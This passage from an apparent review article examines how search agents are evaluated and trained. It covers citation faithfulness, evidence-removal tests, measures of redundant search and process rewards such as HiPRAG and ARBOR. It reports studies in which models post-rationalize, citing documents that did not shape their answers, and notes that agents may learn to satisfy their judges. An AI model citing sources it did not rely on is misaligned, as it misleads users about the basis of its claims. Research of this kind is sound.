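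A benchmark can reduce the confirmation problem by asking about things the model can't know. LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% for the same models on BrowseComp, an older set of hard web questions. People solved about the same share of both (31% and 30%), so the new questions probably aren't harder to research. But models will learn these facts too, so the benchmark will need new questions.

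### Support and actual use

If the model already knew who the architect was, the page from search 1 supports its claim but may not have influenced it, and a groundedness score can't detect whether it did.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew this distinction for citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally affected what the model wrote. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that such citations could lead people to trust incorrect information in fields like law and medicine.

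Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to answer with citations. They copied a few words from its answer into another document and ran the model again. The added words were typically a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", which is no reason to cite the document. When the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

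Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a smaller model and three search agents trained from it. In one case, the untrained model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

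They also checked how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the added words. If any citation counted, this control rate was 100% for passages the model had cited elsewhere in the answer, so a high rate after planting the words would not show that they had an effect. The control rate was zero for uncited passages, and the table shows how often the citation moved to one of these.

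| Question set | Untrained model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training agents to find correct answers didn't make their citations more reliable. R-Search did worse than the untrained model on RAGTruth, and none of the other differences was statistically significant. The study would probably have missed differences of a few percentage points. The agents had to work from five fixed passages, so they might behave differently when they can search.

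Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may move a citation simply because it was instructed to cite the passages, and the words the researchers add give the passage part of the claim. The model could also have learned the answer from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. And a citation that doesn't move doesn't prove that the model used the article. The test shows how easily a citation moves, but to find out whether an answer depends on a piece of evidence, researchers have to remove or change that evidence.

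### Removing and swapping the evidence

*LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer from BrowseComp-Plus and let agents search what was left. Each agent had four attempts at a question and passed if at least one was correct. Six models averaged 26.1% with no search tool, but 6.2% when they could search the reduced collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers take this to mean that agents rely on their own knowledge and use search mainly to confirm it. But agents that trusted their memory would have scored about 26% in both conditions. The failed searches evidently led the real agents to drop or replace answers they would otherwise have given. Some of the remaining documents were misleading, which may have made this worse. An agent that declines to answer because it finds no support also scores zero, although declining would improve its groundedness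 score.

Agents often seemed to overlook supporting documents that were available to them. After retrieving supporting evidence, the four models with reported figures used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. The true figures may be higher, because an agent could use evidence later or without mentioning it.

*Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) reports a smaller change to the evidence. Search tools often show an agent only an excerpt from a page, which can leave out the part the agent needs. The researchers took 55 tasks, replaced the excerpts at one point in the run with better ones from the same documents, and let both the original and altered runs continue. In 30 of the tasks, the original excerpts contained none of the relevant passages available. The agents answered 19 of these correctly with the original excerpts and 24 with the new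 ones.

That suggests the agents did use evidence when they could see it. It also means a run can look redundant because of the search tool. Across the 30 tasks, the agents made about 11 further searches with the original excerpts and about four with the new ones. A judge reading the original runs might blame the agent for continuing to search after finding the right page.

If the agent gives the same answer without the evidence, the result is harder to interpret. In the Orrin Library run, removing the result of search 1 or search 2 alone would leave the architect's name in the other, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the agent used neither. Researchers need to remove both copies together. Even then, a model that already knew the architect could answer from memory, whether or not it had relied on the page the first time.

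Changing a fact can reveal more than removing it. If the page from search 4 named a different town and the agent then gave a river in that town, the agent must have used the page. If it still answered "the Tarrow", it may have ignored the page or noticed that the page conflicted with what it knew. Lin and colleagues make the related point that reading a run shows what information the agent had, but not what the model relied on internally.

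### Chance, model dependence and cost

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when nothing has changed. Across all 55 tasks in *Programmatic Search Agents*, later searches fell from an average of 9.71 to 6.40 with the new excerpts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.07 fewer searches to 0.36 more, so chance could explain it. Researchers should also repeat the unaltered run several times to see how much it varies. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this variation by having the model always choose the most likely next word, but their results describe only one of the ways the model might respond.

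Chance also affects which questions seem to need no search. When training SAAS, Tang and colleagues classified a question as needing no search if the model answered it correctly in at least two of four attempts without searching. A model that is right 30% of the time without searching would pass that test about 35% of the time, so the test can classify a question as needing no search even when the model usually gets it wrong without one.

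The group also changes with the model. As Tang and colleagues trained their model, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. Researchers therefore need to rebuild the group for every model, and the question-level rates for two agents may cover different questions.

Testing every search takes a lot of computation. For a run with 20 searches, Wu and colleagues' method would need 20 partial re-runs and 20 comparisons, and repeating each test five times would raise that to 100 of each. Removing evidence takes even more, because the agent has to continue to a new answer and may search many more times before reaching it. But a sample of searches is enough to estimate an agent's overall over-search rate. With 400 searches chosen at random from many runs, a rate of 28% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

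## Measuring useful and repeated searches in logs

Researchers can learn a lot from the logs of finished runs without re-running the agents, which is slow and costly. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and compared each search's results with human relevance judgments. They used an LLM judge only to grade the final answers.

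All six agents used the same program, search engine and collection of documents. Each search returned the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of the five best matches, and the agents could also open a document in full. Differences in what the agents found must therefore come mainly from the queries they wrote.

### Counting new evidence

To make the relevance judgments, Chen, Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model look for web pages that supported each known answer. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking those pages and marking the passages that justified each clue in the question. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 gold documents, which contain the final answer. When the students checked samples of each other's labels, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

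Liu and Zhu call a search productive if it returns an evidence document the agent hasn't seen before, redundant if it returns only evidence documents the agent already has, and unproductive if it returns none. Cumulative recall after K searches is

Recall(K) = evidence documents found in the first K searches / all evidence documents for the question,

averaged over all questions. A document counts once however often it appears, and a run that ends before search K keeps its final value.

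Suppose the Orrin Library question has three evidence documents: the page naming the architect, the page giving the birthplace, and a page about Halmouth that names the river. Only the Halmouth page is a gold document.

| Search | Evidence document returned | Label | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architect page | Productive | 1/3 |
| 2 | Architect page again | Redundant | 1/3 |
| 3 | None | Unproductive | 1/3 |
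| 4 | Birthplace page | Productive | 2/3 |

Between 77.5% and 93.6% of the agents' searches found no new evidence, partly because each question had only about six documents to find. gpt-oss-120b averaged 32 searches per question, so fewer than one in five could have been productive even if it had found each document separately. The judgments also leave out some pages that could help an agent reach the right answer, because the students only needed enough documents to support it. A search that rules out a wrong candidate will therefore usually count as unproductive.

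### Evidence never found and evidence misused

Liu and Zhu divide wrong answers into two groups. A retrieval gap means the agent never found a gold document, and a utilization gap means it found at least one but still failed. Unfinished runs count as failures.

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the failures for five agents and 48.0% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate (69.2% and 68.6%), so accuracy alone would not show a developer that most of Kimi's failures were utilization gaps and most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps.

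The utilization gap probably includes some failures to search. A gold document contains the answer, but the agent may not recognise it. If the agent had found the Halmouth page before it knew where Venn was born, it would have had no reason to answer "the Tarrow". Liu and Zhu distinguish runs that found every gold document from runs that found only some. In 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, at least one gold document was missing. An agent may also have received a gold document without seeing the answer in it. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer doesn't appear in the first 512 tokens of any gold document, so the agent would have had to open one to see it.

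The split also depends on how researchers treat unfinished runs. When Liu and Zhu left them out, the share of retrieval gaps fell from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi. The unfinished runs must therefore have been more likely than the others to lack a gold document. Liu and Zhu instead explain Tongyi's fall by saying that its unfinished runs had often found gold documents already, but removing such runs would have raised the share.

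When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o all the evidence documents and no search tool, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, so perfect searching wouldn't have fixed every failure. They also suggest that fixing the format could correct about a fifth of Kimi's wrong answers, because the text of those answers closely resembled the gold answer. That is probably too optimistic, since their measure would count "1985" as a formatting error if the gold answer were "1984".

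### Search effort and accuracy

Accuracy was highest for the agent that searched least and lowest for the one that searched most. Context here means the amount of text in the model's input at the end of a run. A repeated query is nearly identical to the one before it.

| Agent | Accuracy | Gold documents found | Median searches | Median context (thousand tokens) | Repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
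| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 52 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 68 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 72 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 66 | 0.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 84 | 1.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 86 | 5.0% |

Across the six agents, accuracy correlated at 0.99 with cumulative recall after 25 searches and at 0.16 with context size. Liu and Zhu checked these figures by resampling the questions and by leaving out one agent at a time, and the recall result held up. But six agents are a small sample. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.91 to almost 1 for recall and from −0.75 to 0.86 for context size. With an interval as wide as the second, we can't tell whether context size is related to accuracy.

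The context result also depends on which average is used. Liu and Zhu used each agent's mean context. With the medians in the table, the correlation is −0.81, which would mean that more accurate agents strongly tended to use less context.

Across six agents, the rate of repeated queries had a rank correlation of −0.83 with accuracy, and Liu and Zhu call it the cleanest behavioural predictor of failure. Only gpt-oss-120b repeated more than 1.5% of its queries, and the rates for the other five agents differ very little. Without gpt-oss-120b the correlation falls to −0.70, and with five agents, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong almost a quarter of the time.

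Other studies found that systems that searched more were also more accurate. In Chen, Ma and colleagues' 2025 results on the same questions, o3 and GPT-5 made 22 to 24 searches per question and reached 63% and 70% accuracy, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 9 or 10 and reached 33% to 37%. *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, found the same pattern, and GPT-5.1-search did poorly with fewer than two searches per question.

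These findings can fit together, because an agent that stops after two searches has probably missed something, while one still searching after 30 has probably failed to find what it needs. Rousseau and colleagues found that GPT-based agents generally searched more when the documents got worse, especially at higher reasoning effort.

The best evidence that finding better documents improves accuracy comes from changing the search engine while keeping the same agent. Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced BM25, an older keyword-matching method, with the search engine that Liu and Zhu later used. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, and its searches per question fell slightly, from 23.2 to 21.7.

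### Comparing agents on the same question

Hard questions lead to longer runs and more wrong answers, which could make searching look harmful. To control for difficulty, Liu and Zhu compared agents that had tried the same question. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others only 2.2%. Agents therefore rarely answered correctly from parametric knowledge alone, although it may have helped them write better queries.

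When agents disagreed on a question, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the last new piece of evidence. An agent normally stops once it thinks it has the answer, so failing to find it makes a run longer. These differences therefore don't show that searching less would have made the wrong agents correct.

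When Liu and Zhu compared runs on the same question, agents that repeated more queries were slightly less likely to find a gold document. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for which agent had made each run, so weaker agents may repeat queries more often without the repetition causing them to fail.

Liu and Zhu also tested agents on the live web, using 200 questions from BrowseComp. There were no relevance judgments, so an LLM judged whether each run had gathered enough facts to answer the question. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of questions for which the agent had gathered enough facts, and 0.12 with the number of searches and page visits. These figures come from only four agents, because the other two didn't finish within the budget. One of those two, gpt-oss-120b, had the lowest accuracy and the most searches in the main study, so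 this is a weak test of the relation between effort and accuracy.

### A limit of 20 searches

Liu and Zhu estimate that agents would keep 86% to 92% of their accuracy if every run stopped after 20 searches. They started with the questions each agent had answered correctly and removed those where the first gold document arrived after search 20. The estimate assumes that an agent stopped after 20 searches would have given the same answer as in the full run.

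That assumption is generous, because one gold document may not be enough. For example, an agent might find the Halmouth page in search 19 but not learn Venn's birthplace until search 25. The estimate would count this run as safe, even though at search 20 the agent could only have guessed. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that a real limit could reduce accuracy by more than the estimate.

A 20-search limit could also reduce accuracy less for some agents. Tongyi gave no answer to 38.0% of the questions, mostly because it ran out of context, and making it answer after 20 searches might produce correct answers to some of them. Developers would need to run the agents with the limit to check this. The limit would also save fewer searches than it seems to, because four of the six agents already made fewer than 20 searches, or only slightly more, on a typical question.

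### How queries change in real use

Benchmarks may not resemble the way people use search agents. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests made between June and December 2025 to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for agents. The log contains queries but doesn't record which run each belongs to, so they reconstructed the runs by grouping queries from the same internet address that continued the same topic and were no more than ten minutes apart. This gave 3.97 million sessions, just under half of which had only one query.

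They then had gpt-5-nano classify each change from one query to the next in a sample of sessions with two to ten queries. The last column shows what share of the documents returned by either search were returned by both.

| Type of change | What the agent does | Share of changes | Shared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization | Adds a constraint, such as narrowing Napoleon's campaigns to Italy in 1796 | 22% | 23% |
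| Generalization | Drops a constraint | 9% | 23% |
| Exploration | Moves to another side of the same topic | 37% | 7% |
| Repetition | Sends the same query or a near-duplicate | 32% | 78% |

A second model gave the same label to 95% of a sample of 2,000 changes, but the researchers don't report a comparison with human labels. The overlap in results gives some independent support for the repetition label and helps explain why repeated queries so rarely led to good evidence in SeekBench.

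Repetition was more common when agents were looking up facts (34% of changes) than when they were comparing or analysing things (18%). In fact-seeking sessions, it rose to 43% by the ninth step. Agents may repeat themselves more as a search goes on, but sessions with easy questions also end sooner, so a larger share of those left at step nine are difficult.

The way the researchers grouped requests into sessions could also have inflated these rates. The 14.44 million requests came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, so much of the traffic must come from automated experiments. Developers often run an agent several times on the same question. If those runs overlapped, their similar queries could end up in one session and look like repetition by a single agent. Ning and colleagues removed unusual bursts of repeats and checked some sessions by hand, but they couldn't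 tell parallel runs apart by internet address.

On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in earlier results, which suggests that agents often build on what they retrieve. The figure for repetition was only 21%, partly because a query with no new words scores 0.

### New queries that return old pages

An agent can write a new query and still get the same pages. Document novelty, a measure in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), is the share of a search's results that haven't appeared earlier in the run. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked it in 26,482 runs by Tongyi DeepResearch, using four search engines that each returned ten documents per search.

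All ten documents in the first search were new. The average number of new documents fell to 7.6 in the second search, 6.6 in the third and 3.9 from the eighth onward. More than half of the pages the agent had opened came up again later, and 44% of those reappearances were at the top of the list.

Some of this redundancy comes from the search engine, which receives each query without a record of what the agent has already read, so it would be wrong to blame the agent for every repeated page. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a search engine to also use the main question, the earlier queries and the agent's latest reasoning, and to rank pages lower if the agent had already read them. With this engine, Tongyi answered 49.2% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 45.3% with a version that received only the current query.

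A search that seems to have produced nothing may still prove useful several steps later. The researchers collected another set of runs in which the search tool listed earlier results separately, so that the agent could still open them. In 27% of the cases where the agent opened a useful page, an earlier search had already returned that page.

### Redundancy under different definitions

Two more studies show how much the definition matters. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models look up simple facts, such as the publication years of five books. Some agents searched for themselves and others delegated each lookup to a second agent. An LLM judge decided whether consecutive queries about the same item were the same search in different words, like "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". It classified 9% of 5,577 pairs as the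 same search.

The judge matched the majority vote of three people on 97% of a sample, but kappa was only 0.65, because repeats were rare. The sample covered only book questions and two of the four models, leaving out Qwen, which repeated itself most.

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a much broader definition. Its agents, built on two sizes of Qwen3.5, worked on GAIA questions with tools for searching, opening pages, running Python and reading files. An LLM judge marked a call as removable if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighbouring call. The judge marked 68.0% of calls as removable in 221 runs, and 61.0% in a separate set of runs by the smaller model.

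The table lists these rates with others from the same studies and one from *PrimeSeeker*, which covers four collections of runs made to train search agents.

| Source | What counts as redundant | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *PrimeSeeker* | A search that exactly repeats an earlier one | 0.1–3.1% of searches |
| Liu and Zhu | A query nearly identical to the one before | 0.0–5.0% of query changes |
| Stojanovska and colleagues | The same search as the one before, reworded | 9% of query pairs |
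| Ye and colleagues | A call that closely matches an earlier one in tool, input and result | 16% of calls |
| Ning and colleagues | An identical or near-duplicate query | 32% of query changes |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | A document the agent has already received | 61% of results from the eighth search onward |
| Ye and colleagues | A call the agent could have skipped or merged | 61–68% of calls |
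| Liu and Zhu | A search that finds no new evidence document | 77.5–93.6% of searches |

Wu and colleagues re-ran agents and found over-search rates of 20% to 28%. These rates measure something different from repeated searches, because a model can be able to answer a query without searching even if it has never sent that query before.

### Definitions, agents and tasks

Most of the spread comes from differences in definition. Liu and Zhu's two rows come from the same runs, so differences between agents or questions can't explain why one rate is at most 5.0% and the other at least 77.5%.

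Ye and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their strict rule for close matches flagged 1,307 of all 7,964 calls. The untrained smaller model made about 4,090 of the 7,964. Even if every flagged call came from that model, the rule would have flagged only 32% of its calls, while the judge labelled 61% of them removable.

The second search in the Orrin Library run shows how this happens. Liu and Zhu measure the similarity of two queries by dividing the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words in the two. "Who designed the Orrin Library" and "Orrin Library architect name" share two of seven words, for a similarity of 0.29, well below the 0.85 that counts as a repeat. The close-match rule would probably miss it too, because the queries differ even though the results are the same. A judge who looked for reworded searches might count it as a repeat, and one who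 checked for new evidence would.

Differences between agents are smaller but still large enough to matter. In *MARS* (2026), a method for training multilingual search agents, 4.89% of search commands were duplicates when the training penalised redundancy and 22.33% when it didn't. An agent's setup also has an effect. GPT-5 reworded the same search in 8% of pairs when it worked alone and in 19% when it delegated. Telling agents not to repeat themselves barely helped. Qwen's rate on book questions fell from 19.4% to 17.7%, while GPT-5's rose from 4.4% to 6.6%.

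The task also matters, as Qwen repeated 19% of its searches about product launches and 31% of those about Nobel laureates. The gap between the 9% that Stojanovska and colleagues found and the 32% that Ning and colleagues found in the DeepResearchGym logs is harder to explain. Ning and colleagues used a looser definition, but they also studied unknown agents on unknown tasks and had to reconstruct the sessions. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

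Tool errors can also distort the rates. Liu and Zhu initially measured a repeat rate of 4.8% for Tongyi, almost as high as gpt-oss-120b's. The rate fell to 1.5% when they excluded searches that the tool had rejected because of their format. The agent had been retrying searches that never ran. In a log that records queries but not errors, these retries would look like pointless repetition.

### Whether a search was worth trying

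All these measures are applied to a search after its results are known. A log can show that a search found nothing new, but not whether it was reasonable for the agent to try it. TRACE's penalty for a second consecutive search with no gain has the same limitation. Ye and colleagues' judge labelled the smaller model's calls with even more hindsight, because it was given the correct answer and the whole run.

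In one of Liu and Zhu's examples, a question described a US state through clues about its capital, its population growth and its border, and asked for the state bird. Kimi tried candidates including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and reached Idaho after 37 searches. Most of those searches probably found no evidence document, but Kimi got the answer by ruling out states. GLM 5.1 settled early on a region of India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and gave the wrong bird after 38 searches.

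On another question, Kimi's guessing failed after 90 searches, while GLM found the answer with 37. Kimi took a similar approach to both questions, so we can call its searches sensible in one run and wasteful in the other only because we know how each run ended.

It is better to judge a late search by how often searches at that stage succeed. Liu and Zhu's figures give more reason to keep searching than they suggest when they say that an agent rarely recovers late what it misses early. The agent that found gold documents most often found at least one on 86.0% of questions. After 25 searches, it was 4 to 10 percentage points below that total, so it had found none on 18% to 24% of questions. It later found one in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of those cases. For the agent that found them least often, the share was between a tenth and a fifth. Both shares were higher among runs that continued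 past 25 searches, since some runs had already ended.

Whether those odds justify more searching depends on the cost of a search and the value of a right answer, which the log doesn't record. Labellers could at least avoid hindsight by judging each search with the later steps hidden. They would see the question, the earlier results and the agent's reasoning, and decide whether the next query was sensible. Liu and Zhu's logs include the agent's reasoning, but Ning and colleagues' logs do not.

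## Training agents on the scores

Developers can also reward an agent during training for scoring well on these measures. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each question several times, and the training program makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, the Orrin Library run gets the same reward as it would without its two wasted searches. Shao and colleagues found that agents trained with answer-only rewards answered better but didn't ground more of their reasoning.

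Rewarding only answers also wastes training data. GRPO, a common training method, compares runs on the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when every run earns the same reward. In the *ARBOR* experiments, all eight runs earned the same reward for the answer and its format on 41% to 48% of questions, but a process reward can still differ between those runs.

### Search-R2's reward for useful searches

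He and colleagues used this reward to train Search-R2:

R = A × (1 + U / M),

where A is 1 if the answer exactly matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise, M is the number of searches, and U is the number that a judge considers useful. The judge is a small model with 7 billion parameters. It sees the question, the gold answer and the results of every search in order. Its prompt tells it to count a search as useful if the results contain even a partial clue to the answer, and not to count irrelevant results or duplicates.

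In the Orrin Library run, the judge should count searches 1 and 4, so U / M is 2/4 and the reward is 1.5. Without searches 2 and 3, the reward would be 2.0.

Both versions earn this bonus even though the agent never looked up the river. If the agent added a successful search for the river to the shorter run, the reward would stay at 2.0, while a failed search would lower it to 1.67. An agent that already has the right river in mind therefore gains no reward by checking it.

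U / M is undefined for a run with no searches, because both numbers are zero, and He and colleagues give no rule for this case. If their program uses 0, a correct answer from memory earns 1.0, and the agent could double its reward with one useful search that it didn't need. If the program uses 1, a lucky guess earns 2.0. Giving such runs the average bonus of the other runs would be a reasonable compromise.

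### What the reward added

He and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and measured the average share of exact matches on seven question sets.

| Model | Search-R1 | Adding repair of faulty runs | Adding the density reward | Also training the repair step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 43.4% | 44.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.6% | 49.3% | 49.5% | 50.8% |

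The density reward added 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 points, while the repair step added 3.4 to 3.9. On the largest model, more than half of the density reward's gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The training questions came from NQ, where accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and HotpotQA, where it didn't change. He and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so chance could explain differences of this size.

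The reward may have improved the searches without improving the answers, but the ablation measured only accuracy. GPT-5.1 compared runs from the complete Search-R2 with runs from Search-R1, so the better scores could have come from the repair step.

He and colleagues' training reward covered two of the qualities that GPT-5.1 scored. It rewarded information density, and it covered non-redundancy by giving duplicates no credit. Search-R2 won more often on these two qualities than on any other. The result is partly circular, although GPT-5.1 is a different judge and didn't see the gold answer. These wins are therefore weaker evidence of good searching in general than wins on qualities the agent wasn't trained for. Scoring agents trained with and without the density reward would show what the reward changed.

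### HiPRAG's check on every step

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, rewarded agents for avoiding both over-search and under-search. Most of the team had also worked on *Search Wisely*, whose re-run test is slow to use in training. HiPRAG makes the agent write its reasoning as separate steps, each with or without a search, so that a program can check them individually:

- For a step with a search, the model under training answers the query by itself, without seeing the rest of the run. GPT-4.1 mini compares this answer with the step's conclusion. If they are equivalent, the search counts as over-search.
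- For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and logic using its own knowledge. An error counts as under-search.

The over-search check is fast because it gives the model only a short query, but that leaves out everything the agent has already retrieved. In the Orrin Library run, a model that can't identify the architect from memory can't answer the second query, so the check would pass the repeated search. The older re-run test would catch it because it keeps the earlier results.

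This may be a real weakness. *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows a HiPRAG agent that asked whether two universities were public, reached the right conclusion, and then sent exactly the same query again.

The reward is

R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4 × A × F × (good steps / all steps),

where A is 1 for a correct answer and F is 1 for the required format. A run with both earns between 1.0 and 1.4. For a model that doesn't know the architect, all five steps of the Orrin Library run would probably pass, including the claim about the Tarrow, which is true. The run would then earn the maximum of 1.4 despite its repeated search and unsupported claim. Runs without searches cause no difficulty here, because the ratio counts every step and the format requires at least one.

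### HiPRAG's results

Wu and colleagues trained six agents with the bonus and six without it. The table shows averages over seven question sets, first without the bonus and then with it. PPO is another training method.

| Model and training method | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, PPO | 56.4% → 64.8% | 7.3% → 6.0% | 57.6% → 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 58.5% → 64.4% | 8.4% → 4.1% | 52.1% → 33.2% |
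| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 60.3% → 65.4% | 3.8% → 3.2% | 44.0% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PPO | 59.3% → 64.1% | 6.1% → 4.9% | 47.5% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 61.2% → 67.2% | 5.2% → 2.3% | 43.3% → 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PPO | 53.3% → 64.5% | 7.6% → 6.2% | 33.9% → 29.0% |

According to the abstract, over-search fell from over 27% to 2.3%, but the first figure comes from earlier work that used the slower test. On a comparable basis, that agent's over-search rate fell from 5.2% to 2.3%.

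The accuracy gains are much larger than Search-R2's, and they appear with every model. The 11.2-point gain in the last row probably overstates the bonus's effect, because without the bonus this 7B model did worse than the 3B models trained by the same method. When training became unstable, Wu and colleagues tested the last stable version, which may explain the low score without the bonus. Accuracy here means that the response contains the gold answer, a looser standard than exact match. People who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 98% of them.

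With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and PPO, the HiPRAG agent averaged 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1. The comparison doesn't include an agent that uses HiPRAG's step format without the bonus, so the format could account for part of the reduction.

Most of the accuracy gain came from penalising under-search. For the same model, a bonus based only on under-search raised accuracy from 59.3% to 63.3%. With a bonus based only on over-search, accuracy was 58.8% and the under-search rate rose to 52.7%, because the bonus discouraged searching too much. Using both bonuses raised accuracy to 64.1%.

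The same two judges scored the steps in training and in the final test, so the lower rates could partly reflect agents learning to satisfy those judges. Wu and colleagues checked 200 runs by hand and found the judges correct on 98.3% of over-search decisions and 95.6% of under-search decisions. The under-search figure is better evidence of the judges' accuracy, because over-search was so rare that a judge that never flagged it would have been right about 95% of the time.

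Training with 4-billion-parameter judges lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so developers may not need an expensive judge for this method.

### Rubrics that change during training

HiPRAG's checks stay fixed, but a judge may stop finding differences between runs once an agent has mastered the behaviour it checks. *ARBOR* therefore builds new rubrics as the agent learns:

1. The agent attempts a question eight times. A language model compares the best run with the worst and with the second best, and writes draft rubrics that describe how their searching differed.
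2. A draft survives only if it gives the eight runs different scores and those scores don't tend to fall as the answers improve.
3. After eight drafts have accumulated, the language model merges them into general rubrics that apply to any question. The pool holds at most six.
4. Two rubrics are active at a time. A judge compares pairs of runs under each one, in random order, and ARBOR adds a tenth of the resulting score, measured relative to the group's average, to the reward for the answer. It shrinks below-average scores so that they do less harm.
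5. ARBOR drops a rubric that repeatedly fails to separate runs or whose scores start to favour worse answers.

The most reused rubric favours precise queries about a clearly identified person or thing. The next favours stopping when the evidence is sufficient.

The researchers tested whether reuse matters by comparing four kinds of training. The figures are average accuracy on four question sets, judged by an LLM with access to the gold answer.

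| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 55.6% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| Answers and rubrics written for each question | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.7% |
| Answers and rubrics from comparing runs, used once | 58.6% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| Answers and reusable rubrics | 59.6% | 61.1% | 62.8% |

Reusable rubrics did best at every model size. Rubrics written for each question lowered the largest model's accuracy by 4.1 points, so adding a process reward can make a model less accurate. The test sets contain only 725 questions in total, so a four-point gain is about 30 questions.

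The model that judged the runs in training also graded these answers. To check for bias, the researchers regraded them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the gains over answer-only training hardly changed (3.6, 4.0 and 1.9 points). The agents therefore seem to have given better answers, not just answers that one judge scores highly. The gains in exact match were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.0 points.

ARBOR also reduced the share of questions on which every run was wrong and earned the same reward, from about 14% to 6%. That doesn't prove the agent learned anything useful from those questions, since a judge that picked winners at random would also make the rewards differ. The accuracy results are better evidence. The paper doesn't report how many searches the agents made, so it is unclear whether the rubric about stopping made them more efficient.

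### Stopping at the first correct answer

AutoSearch rewards efficiency more directly. Sun and colleagues first made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model search a fixed number of times per question. On NQ, accuracy barely improved after the first search. On the harder Bamboogle questions, accuracy rose until the third search and then fell, so a single limit wouldn't suit both.

In training, the agent writes a provisional answer after every search. It has searched enough once one of these matches the gold answer. If that takes n searches, each of them earns 0.4/n − 0.05, and each later search loses 0.1. The rewards for the first n searches add up to 0.4 − 0.05n, so the total falls by 0.05 with each additional search needed. The agent also earns a reward when a provisional answer shares more words with the gold answer than any earlier one did, and it loses 0.05 when it retrieves the same information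 again.

With Qwen2.5-3B, the efficiency reward cut searches by more than half without reducing accuracy. The full method averaged 1.36 searches and 44.3% exact match, compared with 3.28 searches and 43.3% without the reward. The 7B version was slightly more accurate than Search-R1 (48.0% against 46.8%) with about half as many searches.

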